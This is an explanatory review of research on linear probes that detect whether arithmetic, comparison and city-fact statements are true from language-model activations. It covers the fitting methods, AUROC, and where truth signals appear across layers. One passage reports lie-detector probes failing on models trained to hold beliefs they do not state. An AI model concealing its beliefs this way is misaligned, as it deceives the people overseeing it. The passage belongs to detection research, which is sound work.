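# Linear probes for the truth of arithmetic and mathematical statements in language models

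## What does it mean to read the truth of an equation from a model's activations?

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces any words of its own. The activations vary with the content of the text, and researchers can record them while the model runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each recorded number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict some property of the text. To probe for truth, researchers give the model statements they already know to be true or false, such as "37 + 15 = 52." and "37 + 15 = 55.", and fit the weights so that true statements score higher than false ones. If the probe also separates true from false statements that weren't used to fit it, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth. Researchers disagree about what it is, and arithmetic is a good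 place to investigate the question.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fitted a probe without truth labels. They gave the model both answers to each yes-or-no question and searched for weights that made the probabilities of the two answers add up to one. Across five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. One of their sample questions is "Is 22+59=237?", though none of their ten datasets covered arithmetic. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used truth labels and a small nonlinear neural network, and reached 71% to 83% accuracy on statements about topics such as cities, animals and companies. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, then argued that a linear probe is enough for simple factual statements, at least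 in the larger models they tried.

### From "37 + 15 = 52." to a list of numbers

The model first cuts the text into tokens, the chunks that make up its fixed vocabulary. Models differ in how they cut numbers. Llama 3 8B has a single token for "347", while Gemma 2 9B splits every number into digits (Baeumel, Gurgurov et al., *Modular Arithmetic*, 2025). So "37" is one token in Llama and two in Gemma.

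Each token then becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries. At every layer, the model updates each token's vector using only that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

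Because of the one-way flow, the hidden state at "37" cannot reflect anything about 15 or 52. At the equals sign, the model has all it needs to compute the sum, but not the stated result. A hidden state can reflect whether the two match only from "52" onwards. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probe the full stop in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the source of the example equation, because it comes after the whole equation.

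The full stop can hold information about the whole statement, and Marks and Tegmark tested whether it does in LLaMA-2-13B, using statements about cities. They ran the model on the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:", and then replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the claim true. Some of the replacements that pushed the model's answer towards TRUE were at the city's name and at the very end of the prompt, as one would expect. The others were at the last word of the statement and its full stop, which suggests that the model gathers a summary of the sentence there.

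The full stop looks like a safer position to probe than the last token before it. Marks and Tegmark found that hidden states at the last word sometimes cluster by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" group together whether they are true or false. In an equation, the last token before the full stop belongs to the proposed result, so much of the hidden state at "52" presumably represents the number itself. The choice may matter little in practice, since *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compared the two positions on factual sentences and found little difference.

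Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer because true and false statements separated best at different layers for different tasks.

### Fitting the weights

Write *h* for the hidden state. A linear probe computes

p(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight and sums the results, and *b* is a constant that shifts the total up or down. The function σ then converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, with a total of zero giving 0.5. Training the probe changes only *w* and *b*, not the model. The vector *w* is the truth direction, since moving a hidden state along it raises the score fastest. Some researchers, including Poulis and colleagues, leave out *b* and instead subtract the average hidden state μ from every *h*, which is equivalent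 to setting b = −w·μ.

The two usual ways to find *w* are logistic regression and the difference-in-means, or mass-mean, method. Logistic regression adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average loss, which is −log p for each true statement and −log(1 − p) for each false one, so confident mistakes add the most. Poulis and colleagues fitted their probes for one-operation arithmetic this way on 700 equations and tested them on 300 others. The difference-in-means method needs no such search. It subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones: w = μ(true) − μ(false).

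A toy case with two-dimensional hidden states shows how they can disagree. Suppose truth moves the hidden state by (2, 0), and larger numbers in the equation move it by (1, 1). These two shifts produce the four states in the table.

| Statement | Hidden state | p(true), difference in means | p(true), logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 = 8. | (2, 0) | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 37 + 15 = 52. | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
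| 3 + 5 = 9. | (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 37 + 15 = 55. | (1, 1) | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The true statements average (2.5, 0.5) and the false ones (0.5, 0.5), so the difference in means is w = (2, 0). Putting the boundary halfway between the averages gives b = −3. For "37 + 15 = 52." the total is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 − 3 = 3, and σ(3) is 0.95. Logistic regression, if run long enough, instead approaches the direction (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The last column uses w = (3, −3) and b = −3. These weights cancel the effect of number size, so the probe's output is equally far from 0.5 for all four statements.

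So logistic regression classifies better here, but its direction is not the one along which truth moves the hidden state. The difference in means finds that direction exactly, though number size also affects its scores. Marks and Tegmark prefer it because it finds this direction, and their intervention experiments give that preference some support. They added directions fitted on statements about cities to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction moved the model's answer 77% of the way to the answer it gives for true statements, while the logistic direction moved it only 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter model the figures were 58% and 55%, so the advantage may not hold in larger models.

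The toy case also favors the difference in means, because large and small numbers are equally common among its true and false statements. If most of the true equations had large numbers, the difference between the averages would point partly in the direction of number size, and the probe would also measure number size.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements the probe classifies correctly at a given threshold, normally p = 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

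A probe can have a perfect AUROC but an accuracy no better than chance. Suppose it gives three true equations the scores 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91, and three false ones 0.88, 0.80 and 0.65. Every true equation scores higher than every false one, so the AUROC is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels all six equations true, and its accuracy is 50%. A threshold of 0.9 would raise the accuracy to 100%.

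Azaria and Mitchell had a milder version of this problem with sentences written by the model OPT-6.7b. At the 28th of its 32 layers, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%, because it tended to label sentences true. When they chose the threshold using 30% of the sentences, the threshold was near 0.88 and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. Such shifts are common when a probe is applied to text in a new format. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe fitted on plain sentences separated true from false nearly as well when the sentences were in chat formatting, but its zero point had moved.

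AUROC is therefore the fairer measure of whether the activations contain the information. Accuracy shows whether anyone could use the probe with its existing threshold, and finding the right one takes labelled statements of the new kind, which a user may not have. An AUROC near 0 is also informative, because it means the probe ranks statements almost perfectly in reverse. Poulis and colleagues saw this with a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it ranked nearly all the false negated sentences (those containing "not") above the true ones.

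### Why test probes on mathematics?

One attraction of arithmetic is that the labels are certain, because calculation settles whether 37 + 15 = 52. A probe learns to predict the labels it is given, and if some of these are wrong or debatable, it may do better by following common opinion than by following truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that "France is hexagonal" has no clear truth value, and that one of Azaria and Mitchell's datasets labels as true the claim that humans have five senses. Azaria and Mitchell mention a sentence giving Lima one hour of sunshine a day, which all three of their judges marked false although it is true in winter.

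Researchers can also generate as many new statements as they need. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, each with one correct sum and any number of wrong ones. Researchers can make the statements harder in small steps, by adding an operation or a digit, or replace sums with comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They can also check separately whether the model can do the calculation. The four models that Baeumel and colleagues tested, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, got 98.5% to 100% of three-digit additions and subtractions right when no carrying was involved. If a probe fails on sums this easy, the model's inability to do them is unlikely to be the reason.

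Most of these statements have probably never been written down, either. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17 (0.8%), and found only 2 of 2,000 subtractions. Training sets have changed since then, and two-digit sums such as 37 + 15 must be far more common. Still, a model that gets thousands of three-digit sums right can hardly be recalling each one, whereas recall is the obvious explanation for "Paris is in France".

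Even when the labels in a dataset are certain, a model may be able to classify the equations by a shortcut, depending on how researchers construct the false ones. Poulis and colleagues shift the correct result up or down by a random whole number between 1 and 10, so that the error is not obvious. Of the twenty possible shifts, only −10 and +10 leave the last digit of a sum unchanged. A model that checked only the last digit would therefore catch 90% of the false sums and, with half the sums true, classify 95% of all sums correctly. Checking the last digit requires some arithmetic, but it doesn't establish that the equation is true.

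### Three things a successful probe might be reading

A probe that separates true equations from false ones almost perfectly may be reading truth, meaning that the model has computed the sum, compared it with the number given and stored the result of that comparison. It may instead be reading the model's verdict, which is its tendency to answer yes or no to the statement and matches the truth only as long as the model's arithmetic is correct. Or it may be reading how familiar or plausible the text is. Familiarity is how often the text or its parts occur in the training data, and plausibility is how probable the text is according to the model. These can differ because a model that can add will assign a high probability to the correct result even for a sum that did not appear in its training data.

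On most datasets, all of these rise and fall together, so even perfect accuracy can't show which one a probe is reading. Telling them apart requires statements on which they conflict. For example, a model might wrongly compute 6,417 + 2,388 as 8,795. The table gives the score a probe should produce in this case under each reading.

| Statement | If it reads truth | If it reads the verdict | If it reads familiarity |
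|---|---|---|---|
| 6,417 + 2,388 = 8,805. | high | low | low |
| 6,417 + 2,388 = 8,795. | low | high | low |
| 2 + 2 = 5. | low | low | high |

In the first two rows, plausibility matches the verdict, because the number a model would write is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. This makes plausibility and the verdict hard to separate in arithmetic, harder than in factual text.

There is decent evidence that probes on factual text pick up more than plausibility. Azaria and Mitchell compared their classifier with the probability OPT-6.7b assigned to whole sentences. "The Earth is flat" was thousands of times more probable than "The world is round and rotates", mostly because it is short and often repeated, yet the classifier scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62. Marks and Tegmark found that truth and log-probability correlate at 0.85 in LLaMA-2-70B for plain sentences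 about cities, but at −0.63 for sentences with "not", because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. Probes they trained only to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this sort. However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* still lists among its limitations that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) offers evidence for the verdict reading. Lu, Song and Wang asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported 175 value statements, such as that abortion should be legal, and extracted the main axis along which its hidden states varied, without using truth labels. When the model then judged simple claims about alphabetical order, the positions of its hidden states along this axis had a correlation of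 0.995 with their positions along an axis built from those claims. Expressions like "1+2=4" gave a similarly close match. There is no obvious reason for an axis derived from opinions to track arithmetical truth, so agreement is the more natural description of what it tracks. But on claims this easy, the model's agreement and the truth nearly always coincide, so the correlation cannot show which of the two a probe would follow when the model is wrong.

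Levinstein and Herrmann caution that, under either reading, an accurate probe may not be detecting what the model itself treats as true. Someone could forecast share prices accurately by predicting the opposite of whatever an always-wrong uncle says, but the forecasts would not be the uncle's opinions, and he would not buy shares based on them. Similarly, a probe is fitted to match labels, not to find anything the model acts on, and it might be doing part of the mathematics itself. They also list properties that could pass for truth in a factual dataset, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks", and Marks and Tegmark concede that their own data cannot rule these out. That objection is weaker for arithmetic, because there is no common belief about a sum such as 6,417 + 2,388.

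### Which models the evidence covers

Probing requires recording a model's activations, so nearly all of this work uses open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Most of these models have between 2 and 70 billion parameters, and the four that Poulis and colleagues studied have between 2 and 9 billion. In the typical experiment, the model reads a short statement once and writes nothing. It must do any checking within a fixed number of layers, without writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. The strongest models of late 2026 reason at length before they answer and have solved open problems in mathematics. If a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model cannot tell whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, that does not show a limit on what those stronger models can work out.

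A failed probe also does not show that the small model lacks the information. Poulis and colleagues note that they examined only the final token, and that the model could encode truth non-linearly or across several positions. Evidence from much larger models is mainly about a related problem, lie detection. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Both probes performed much worse on 13 models trained to hold beliefs they did not state, and Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

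## How well do linear probes tell true equations from false ones?

Linear probes separate true equations from false ones well when the equations have one operation, but badly when they have two or three. The fullest evidence comes from tests that Poulis and colleagues published in April 2026. They probed two Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Gemma models (2 and 9 billion), and compared equations with statements about cities. They give the most detail on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

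The equations in the three sets have one, two or three operations. Each set has 1,000 equations, half of them true, that combine whole numbers between 1 and 99 using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. All divisions come out whole, and the result in every false equation is off by 1 to 10. The probes were trained on 700 equations from each set and tested on the rest. Six sets of statements about cities served as a contrast. Some need only recall, and others also need counting.

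| Set | Example | How well a probe trained on the set separates it |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | Well, but only in later layers |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | Poorly |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | Poorly |
| City fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Almost perfectly from layer 4 |
| Negated city fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Almost perfectly |
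| Two city facts | One sentence stating both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany | Almost perfectly |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Almost perfectly |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | AUROC of about 0.75 |
| Counting, six cities and two countries | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | Poorly |

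### Arithmetic truth appears in later layers than recalled facts

By layer 4, a probe can rank nearly all true city facts above the false ones. For equations with one operation, the AUROC is still only about 0.65 at layer 12. If the scores of true and false equations at that layer follow bell curves of equal width, no threshold would classify more than about 61% of them correctly. By layer 25, the probe clearly separates true equations from false ones.

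The delay probably occurs because the model has to work out the result before it can check the equation. Training has already stored the link between Paris and France in the model's weights, so checking a city fact takes little more than a lookup, but most sums have no such stored link. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work that places the calculation in the middle and late layers, and a signal about whether the result is right is unlikely to appear before the model has calculated it.

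The city statements support this explanation. When a statement counts two cities, the model can check each city separately, and truth appears early. When it counts five, the model has to count them, and truth appears about as late as it does for equations. The subject matter and vocabulary are the same, so the delay seems to come from having to compute something, whether or not the text is an equation.

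Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a related delay by a different method in *The Validation Gap*. They gave four small models, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, short worked solutions with errors such as "5 + 8 = 16", and traced which components affected whether the model called the solution valid. The models relied mostly on attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) in the lower and middle layers. These heads check whether the numbers match on the surface. The models did most of the addition in higher layers, after this check. When the researchers added activations from higher layers to lower ones, the models became much better at catching errors.

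So a model can compute the right sum too late for its own check to use it. This fits the finding that arithmetic truth becomes detectable late in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The signal a probe finds at layer 25 may therefore play no part in the model's own judgment. Poulis and colleagues did not test this by intervening on the hidden states.

Good separation in an early layer can also be misleading. For example, the city-fact probe ranked negated sentences in reverse at layers 4 to 10. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states lies along a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not", and how much lies along a stable one. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and by layer 16 the stable direction accounts for more. *Truth is Universal*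 (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), which analyzed layer 12, proposed that truth occupies a plane containing both directions. Poulis and colleagues argue that this plane is a passing stage in the model's processing.

Past the middle layers, the directions for simple city statements also change little from one layer to the next, while those for equations stabilize much less. A researcher who picks one layer because it works well for facts may therefore find no truth direction for arithmetic, or find one that works poorly a few layers later.

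Wording alone can account for part of what a probe appears to find. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a baseline classifier that uses only the words and short word sequences in a statement. After training on Marks and Tegmark's city facts, the baseline got 35% of the negated versions right, which is worse than guessing, so a classifier can get negated sentences backwards even without access to a language model. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the baseline scored close to chance for most datasets.

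Poulis and colleagues report no such baseline for equations, and a few of their false equations may be recognizable without doing the arithmetic. Dividing one positive number by another cannot give zero or a negative number, but subtracting up to 10 from a small quotient often gives one. If all the whole-number divisions are equally likely and these cases were not removed, about 23% of the false divisions would have an impossible result. But if divisions make up a quarter of the one-operation set, that is only about 6% of the false equations, far too few to explain the separation at layer 25.

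### A second operation removes most of the signal

Poulis and colleagues plotted the hidden states at layer 25 along the probe's direction, which best separates true equations from false ones. Equations with one operation form two visible groups. These groups overlap with two operations and overlap more with three.

A probe trained on one-operation equations also does much worse on two operations, and worse again on three. Training on harder equations does not solve the problem, which suggests that the drop isn't simply due to each kind of equation having its own truth direction. A probe trained on two-operation equations reaches an AUROC of only about 0.65 on three-operation ones. A probe trained on three-operation equations scored 0.59 on them when the prompt included a question about whether the equation was correct. With 300 test equations, sampling error alone gives these figures a margin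 of about ±0.06, so 0.59 is probably better than chance but not clearly different from 0.65.

The same boundary appears more sharply in the counting statements. Poulis and colleagues made versions with three and four cities to find where separation starts to drop. It dropped as soon as they added a third city and fell very little further with a fourth and fifth. A probe trained on two cities scored about 0.6 on five. The boundary appeared in all four models, so it isn't specific to one Llama model.

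They also measured how much of the variance in the hidden states at layer 25 lies along the truth direction. The share is 17.01% for simple city facts, but only 1.01% for equations with one operation, 0.67% with two and 0.49% with three. Even the three-operation share is about 20 times what a random direction would account for on average, which is about 0.02% because a hidden state has 4,096 entries.

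True and false equations can separate well along the truth direction even when it holds a small share of the total variance, as with one-operation equations, where the share is only 1.01%. Separation depends on how the variance along the direction divides between the gap separating the two groups and the spread within each. Suppose both groups are bell-shaped and the variance along the direction is 10 out of a total of 1,000, or 1%. If 9 of the 10 come from the gap and 1 from the spread, the AUROC is practically 1. If 1 comes from the gap and 9 from the spread, it is about 0.68.

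The decline from 1.01% to 0.49% is also somewhat ambiguous, because longer equations have more numbers and operators that can vary, which adds to the total variance even if the truth signal stays the same. The plots and the AUROC values are better evidence that the signal itself weakens.

### Probes for equations also work on city facts

The probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on one-operation equations ranked true and false statements about cities with an AUROC of 0.96, far better than it ranked equations with two operations. If the scores follow bell curves, a well-chosen threshold would classify about 89% of the city statements correctly. The probe therefore can't be reading something that exists only in equations, such as whether the last digits match. It could still be reading the outcome of such a check, if the model represents "this looks right" in the same way for sums and for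 cities.

This result was the exception among the plain, uninstructed statements. Arithmetic probes transferred to facts only to a limited extent overall, and probes transferred well mainly among the city facts, their negations and the pairs of facts. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found even less in common between tasks. Its classifiers predicted whether a model's own answer to a question was correct, and failed when applied to another task. Predicting whether an answer is right is a different problem from recognizing a false statement in the text, so the two results do not conflict. But the 0.96 is not evidence that truth probes in general transfer well between tasks.

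Poulis and colleagues then put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The AUROC of the one-operation probe on city facts rose from 0.96 to 1.0. More surprisingly, the probes trained on two and three operations now also separated true from false simple city statements almost perfectly, even though the three-operation probe could barely separate true from false three-operation equations.

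A plausible explanation is that the instruction makes the model judge equations and facts in the same way, and this judgment shifts the hidden states along a shared direction. The model's judgments of the hardest equations are only weakly related to the truth, but 700 labelled examples are apparently enough for training to find the direction. The same direction works almost perfectly on city facts because the model judges nearly all of them correctly. If this explanation is correct, training on hard equations produces a usable probe, and the probe does poorly on those equations because the model judges them poorly.

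Adding an instruction also changes the truth direction. Directions fitted with and without an instruction had low cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Directions fitted under differently worded instructions were close to one another, including instructions that asked for TRUE or FALSE and ones that asked whether the model was able to evaluate the statement. Some of the difference between directions with and without an instruction may come from the change in final token, since an uninstructed statement ends in a full stop and every instructed prompt ends in "Answer:".

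A probe may therefore fail when the prompt changes. Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on plain equations to equations with the instruction. The AUROC fell considerably at the layers where arithmetic truth first appears in plain equations, and recovered somewhat in later layers. The instruction delays the appearance of arithmetic truth, so any probe has less to read at the earlier of these layers. The probes were much less affected on simple city facts, where they did badly at a few layers and then recovered.

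Other kinds of added text also change the direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions for statements with and without context in four models. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and closer together in the middle ones. Adding context also usually increased the distance between true and false statements. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the geometry more than context that agreed with it.

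Poulis and colleagues tested whether the request to judge matters or whether any extra text would have the same effect. They used two control prompts of the same length as the instruction. One put the meaningless words "Green table running bright." before the statement, and the other put "Read the following sentence." Both ended with "Answer:", as the real instruction did. With the meaningless words, truth appeared at about the same layers as it did with no instruction, so neither the added length nor the final "Answer:" explains the delay. The request to read did change the layers at which truth appeared, but it did not produce the same transfer between tasks, so asking the model to assess correctness evidently has an effect beyond that of a neutral instruction.

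The benefit varied by instruction, model and type of statement. An arithmetic-specific instruction, which asked whether the model could evaluate the correctness of an expression, gave weaker transfer to city facts than the general instructions did. In the Gemma models, the instruction mainly improved transfer from the counting statements to the simple facts, not from equations to facts. No instruction made the harder counting statements easy to separate. The evidence that arithmetic and factual truth can share a direction therefore comes mainly from the two Llama models.

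### Why are longer equations harder?

Poulis and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from computing intermediate results and holding them for later use. To check (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, a model must first compute 52 and 4, then divide 52 by 4, then compare the quotient with 13.

One reason this would be hard is that information moves only upwards through the model's layers. If the model finishes computing 52 at layer 20, layers 1 to 20 of later tokens can't use the result, so each further step has to fit into the remaining layers. Writing down "52" avoids this limit because the number then enters the model again at the bottom layer. The truth of an equation with a single operation already appears late, so there may be too few layers left for a second operation and a comparison.

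*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that models of this size do little multi-step arithmetic while reading. The study gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained linear probes to predict the value of each letter, which was always a single digit. Before the models wrote any working, the best probes correctly predicted B, which takes one step, in 29% to 67% of cases, and A, which takes two, in 18% to 26%. Once the models were writing out their steps, accuracy rose to between 93% and 100%.

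Before Llama 3.1 8B wrote anything, probe accuracy was 30% for B and 26% for A. Five of the nine models had the same accuracy for A, 17.8%, which suggests that their probes were just predicting the most common value. Unlike Poulis and colleagues, Kudo and colleagues began each prompt with three examples that showed the steps, so the models did not need to solve the problem in advance.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) later tested the same kind of problem with the model answering directly. An ordinary probe read the intermediate value at the last token of the prompt with up to 58% accuracy. To test whether the model had computed this value and was carrying it forward, Merin took problems the model had answered correctly and replaced its hidden states, at every layer, with those from a different problem. The replacement covered all five tokens from just after the intermediate equation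 up to the one before the answer. If the model had been carrying the value through those tokens, its answer should have changed to match, but it did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. Replacing the hidden states at one of the original numbers changed the answer as expected in 88% to 90% of cases.

So the models can get a two-step problem right without passing the intermediate value along separately. They might combine the original numbers only at the end, or carry a mixture in which no single value stands out. Merin leaves the second possibility open, because in 8% of cases where the two problems had different answers, the replacement made the model give the other problem's answer. Solving the problem without a separate intermediate value fits poorly with Poulis and colleagues' explanation, at least if "holding" a result means storing it as a separate value. It fits better with the broader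 claim that a chain of dependent steps is hard to complete in one reading.

Length could also contribute, since equations with more operations are longer, but Poulis and colleagues' results on cities make it unlikely to be the main cause. A sentence that combines two city facts is longer than any of their example equations, yet the probe classifies such sentences almost perfectly. Adding a third city to a counting statement lengthens it only slightly but causes a large drop in the probe's performance, whereas adding a fourth and fifth makes little difference. No one seems to have tested length directly in arithmetic, for example by writing out a single addition as a long sentence.

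The size of the numbers is a more serious confound. One operation can give a result as large as 99 × 99 = 9,801, and a two-operation equation could reach 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299. A false result that is off by 7 is then very close to the true one in relative terms, and a small model may be unable to calculate such a product at all. Adding operations therefore makes the individual calculations harder as well as more numerous. A set of two-operation equations that used only small numbers, such as (3 + 4) − 2 = 5, would help separate the effect of number size from that of the number of operations.

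Another possibility is that the hidden states contain the truth of longer equations in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Numbers may be stored this way. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that a plain linear probe was poor at reading numerical results, while a small neural network and a probe that treats numbers as points on a circle did well. But a logistic probe, which also computes weighted sums, did well too, so the plain linear probe's failure may have more to do with how it turned its output into a number. Training a small neural network on the hidden states of three-operation equations would take little compute and could show whether they contain nonlinear information about truth.

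The truth could also be present at a token other than the last. Information can also be present at the last token without an ordinary probe detecting it, as Merin showed with word problems. Merin made ten versions of each problem, differing in a single digit, and removed everything the ten had in common from their hidden states. In three models, a probe could then identify the digit from the last token with an average accuracy of 79% to 88%, compared with 10% for guessing. An ordinary probe, which is given one problem at a time, was 12% to 27% accurate. Even with about 45,000 training questions, its accuracy never passed 52%.

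That is a strong warning against concluding too much from a failed probe, but it applies less to bare equations. The ordinary probe did badly because the word problems varied so much in everything else. Merin found that on plain additions, which differ only in their numbers, the ordinary probe could read both numbers with 96% to 100% accuracy. The equations of Poulis and colleagues are much closer to plain additions than to word problems, although their operators and brackets vary. Their three-operation probe also works well on city facts, which suggests that the training found a meaningful direction.

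Poulis and colleagues did not measure how accurately the models judge these equations when asked, which would be the most helpful thing to know. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is right about 60% of three-operation equations, the probe fails because the model cannot tell true equations from false ones either. If it is right about 90%, the probe is missing information that the model can use. Other tests do not settle this, but they suggest that either result is plausible. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B answered 75.4% of a set of arithmetic prompts correctly and Llama-3.2-3B answered 65.0%. On pairs of valid and invalid solutions with a single-digit addition, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct judged 88% of pairs correctly, Qwen2.5-1.5B 61%, and a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained for mathematics 99%.

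The last comparison also suggests that better training could change the limit without any increase in model size. It is unclear whether size affects the limit, because no one appears to have repeated the equation tests on models larger than 9 billion parameters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth directions are more consistent in more capable models, but it tested logical variations of statements and question answering instead of equations. The closest arithmetic evidence comes from Kudo and colleagues, who tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. Before the model wrote anything, probes read one-step values with 50.5% accuracy at 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 67.4% at 32 billion. For two-step values, accuracy was about 18% at all three sizes.

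## What do probes on number comparisons show?

A comparison should be easier to check than a sum, because both numbers are in the text and the model only has to put them in order. Marks and Tegmark included two sets of comparisons in their 2023 work on the LLaMA-2 models. One set has statements of the form "x is larger than y" and the other has "x is smaller than y", with numbers written as words from fifty-one to ninety-nine. They left out multiples of ten, which leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. Each set has one statement for every ordered pair, so half of its statements are true, and each pair makes a true statement in only one of the two sets.

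The comparisons use a narrow range of numbers because LLaMA-13B represents their size on an uneven scale, where one and ten are much further apart than fifty and sixty. With small numbers included, differences in size would have dominated the plots.

These plots show the hidden states along the two axes on which they vary most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones in both sets, but in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction in both sets.

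*How High Is 0.6?* reports that a difference-in-means probe trained only on "larger" statements classified 7% of "smaller" statements correctly in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. A linear classifier that used only the wording got 0%. It can classify the "larger" statements by giving "ninety-nine", for example, a high weight as the first number and a low weight as the second, but the same weights are wrong on every "smaller" statement. The 13B probe behaves almost the same way, as if it depended on the order of the numbers and not on the word between them. The 70B result is less impressive than the plot suggests, since 55% is barely better than guessing.

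### The reversal in numbers

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the hidden states contain two features that a probe can confuse. One correlates with truth in both sets, and the other correlates with truth in one set and falsehood in the other. For comparisons, the second feature could be "the first number is bigger".

Suppose the hidden state is (f, t), where f is 3 if the first number is bigger and −3 if it is smaller, and t is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The table shows the scores from two difference-in-means probes, which label a statement true if its score is above zero.

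| Statement | Hidden state | Score after training on "larger" only | Score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety-one is larger than fifty-two. | (3, 1) | 20 | 2 |
| Fifty-two is larger than ninety-one. | (−3, −1) | −20 | −2 |
| Fifty-two is smaller than ninety-one. | (−3, 1) | −16 | 2 |
| Ninety-one is smaller than fifty-two. | (3, −1) | 16 | −2 |

Training on "larger" statements alone gives the direction (3, 1) − (−3, −1) = (6, 2). This direction depends mostly on f, so it classifies "larger" statements correctly but gets every "smaller" statement wrong. When training includes both sets, the true statements average (0, 1) and the false ones (0, −1), so f cancels out. The direction is then (0, 2), which classifies all four cases correctly.

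The outcome depends on which feature is stronger. If f were ±1 and t were ±3, training on "larger" alone would give (2, 6), and the true "smaller" statement would score 2 × (−1) + 6 × 3 = 16, which is correct. If f and t were equally strong, that statement would score zero. The rise from 7% to 55% would fit a truth feature that is weaker than the other feature in the 13B model and about as strong in the 70B model.

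Marks and Tegmark also took the probes trained on both sets and tested them on statements such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'." In the two larger models, every training method they tried gave accuracy above 95%. The difference-in-means probe reached 97% in both models, while a wording-only classifier got 49%. The order of two numbers doesn't help in judging a translation, so the probe must have found something that comparisons and translations share. It could not have computed this from f and the choice of word, because changing the word reverses what f implies about truth, and no weighted sum of the two can reproduce that.

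Marks and Tegmark also used these directions in their intervention test on false Spanish statements, and the results are harder to interpret. The direction trained on "larger" statements alone moved the 13B model's answer 71% of the way to its answer for true statements. The direction trained on both sets moved it only 26%, although that probe was more accurate on the Spanish statements. In the 70B model, the figures were 67% and 66%. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

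In the example, both directions have the same t component, so any extra effect of (6, 2) must come from f. The feature that reverses between the two sets may therefore be broader than the order of two numbers, and may also influence the 13B model's answers about Spanish. A direction fitted only to separate likely from unlikely text moved the 13B model's answer 70% of the way, so a direction can strongly affect the answer without being a good guide to truth.

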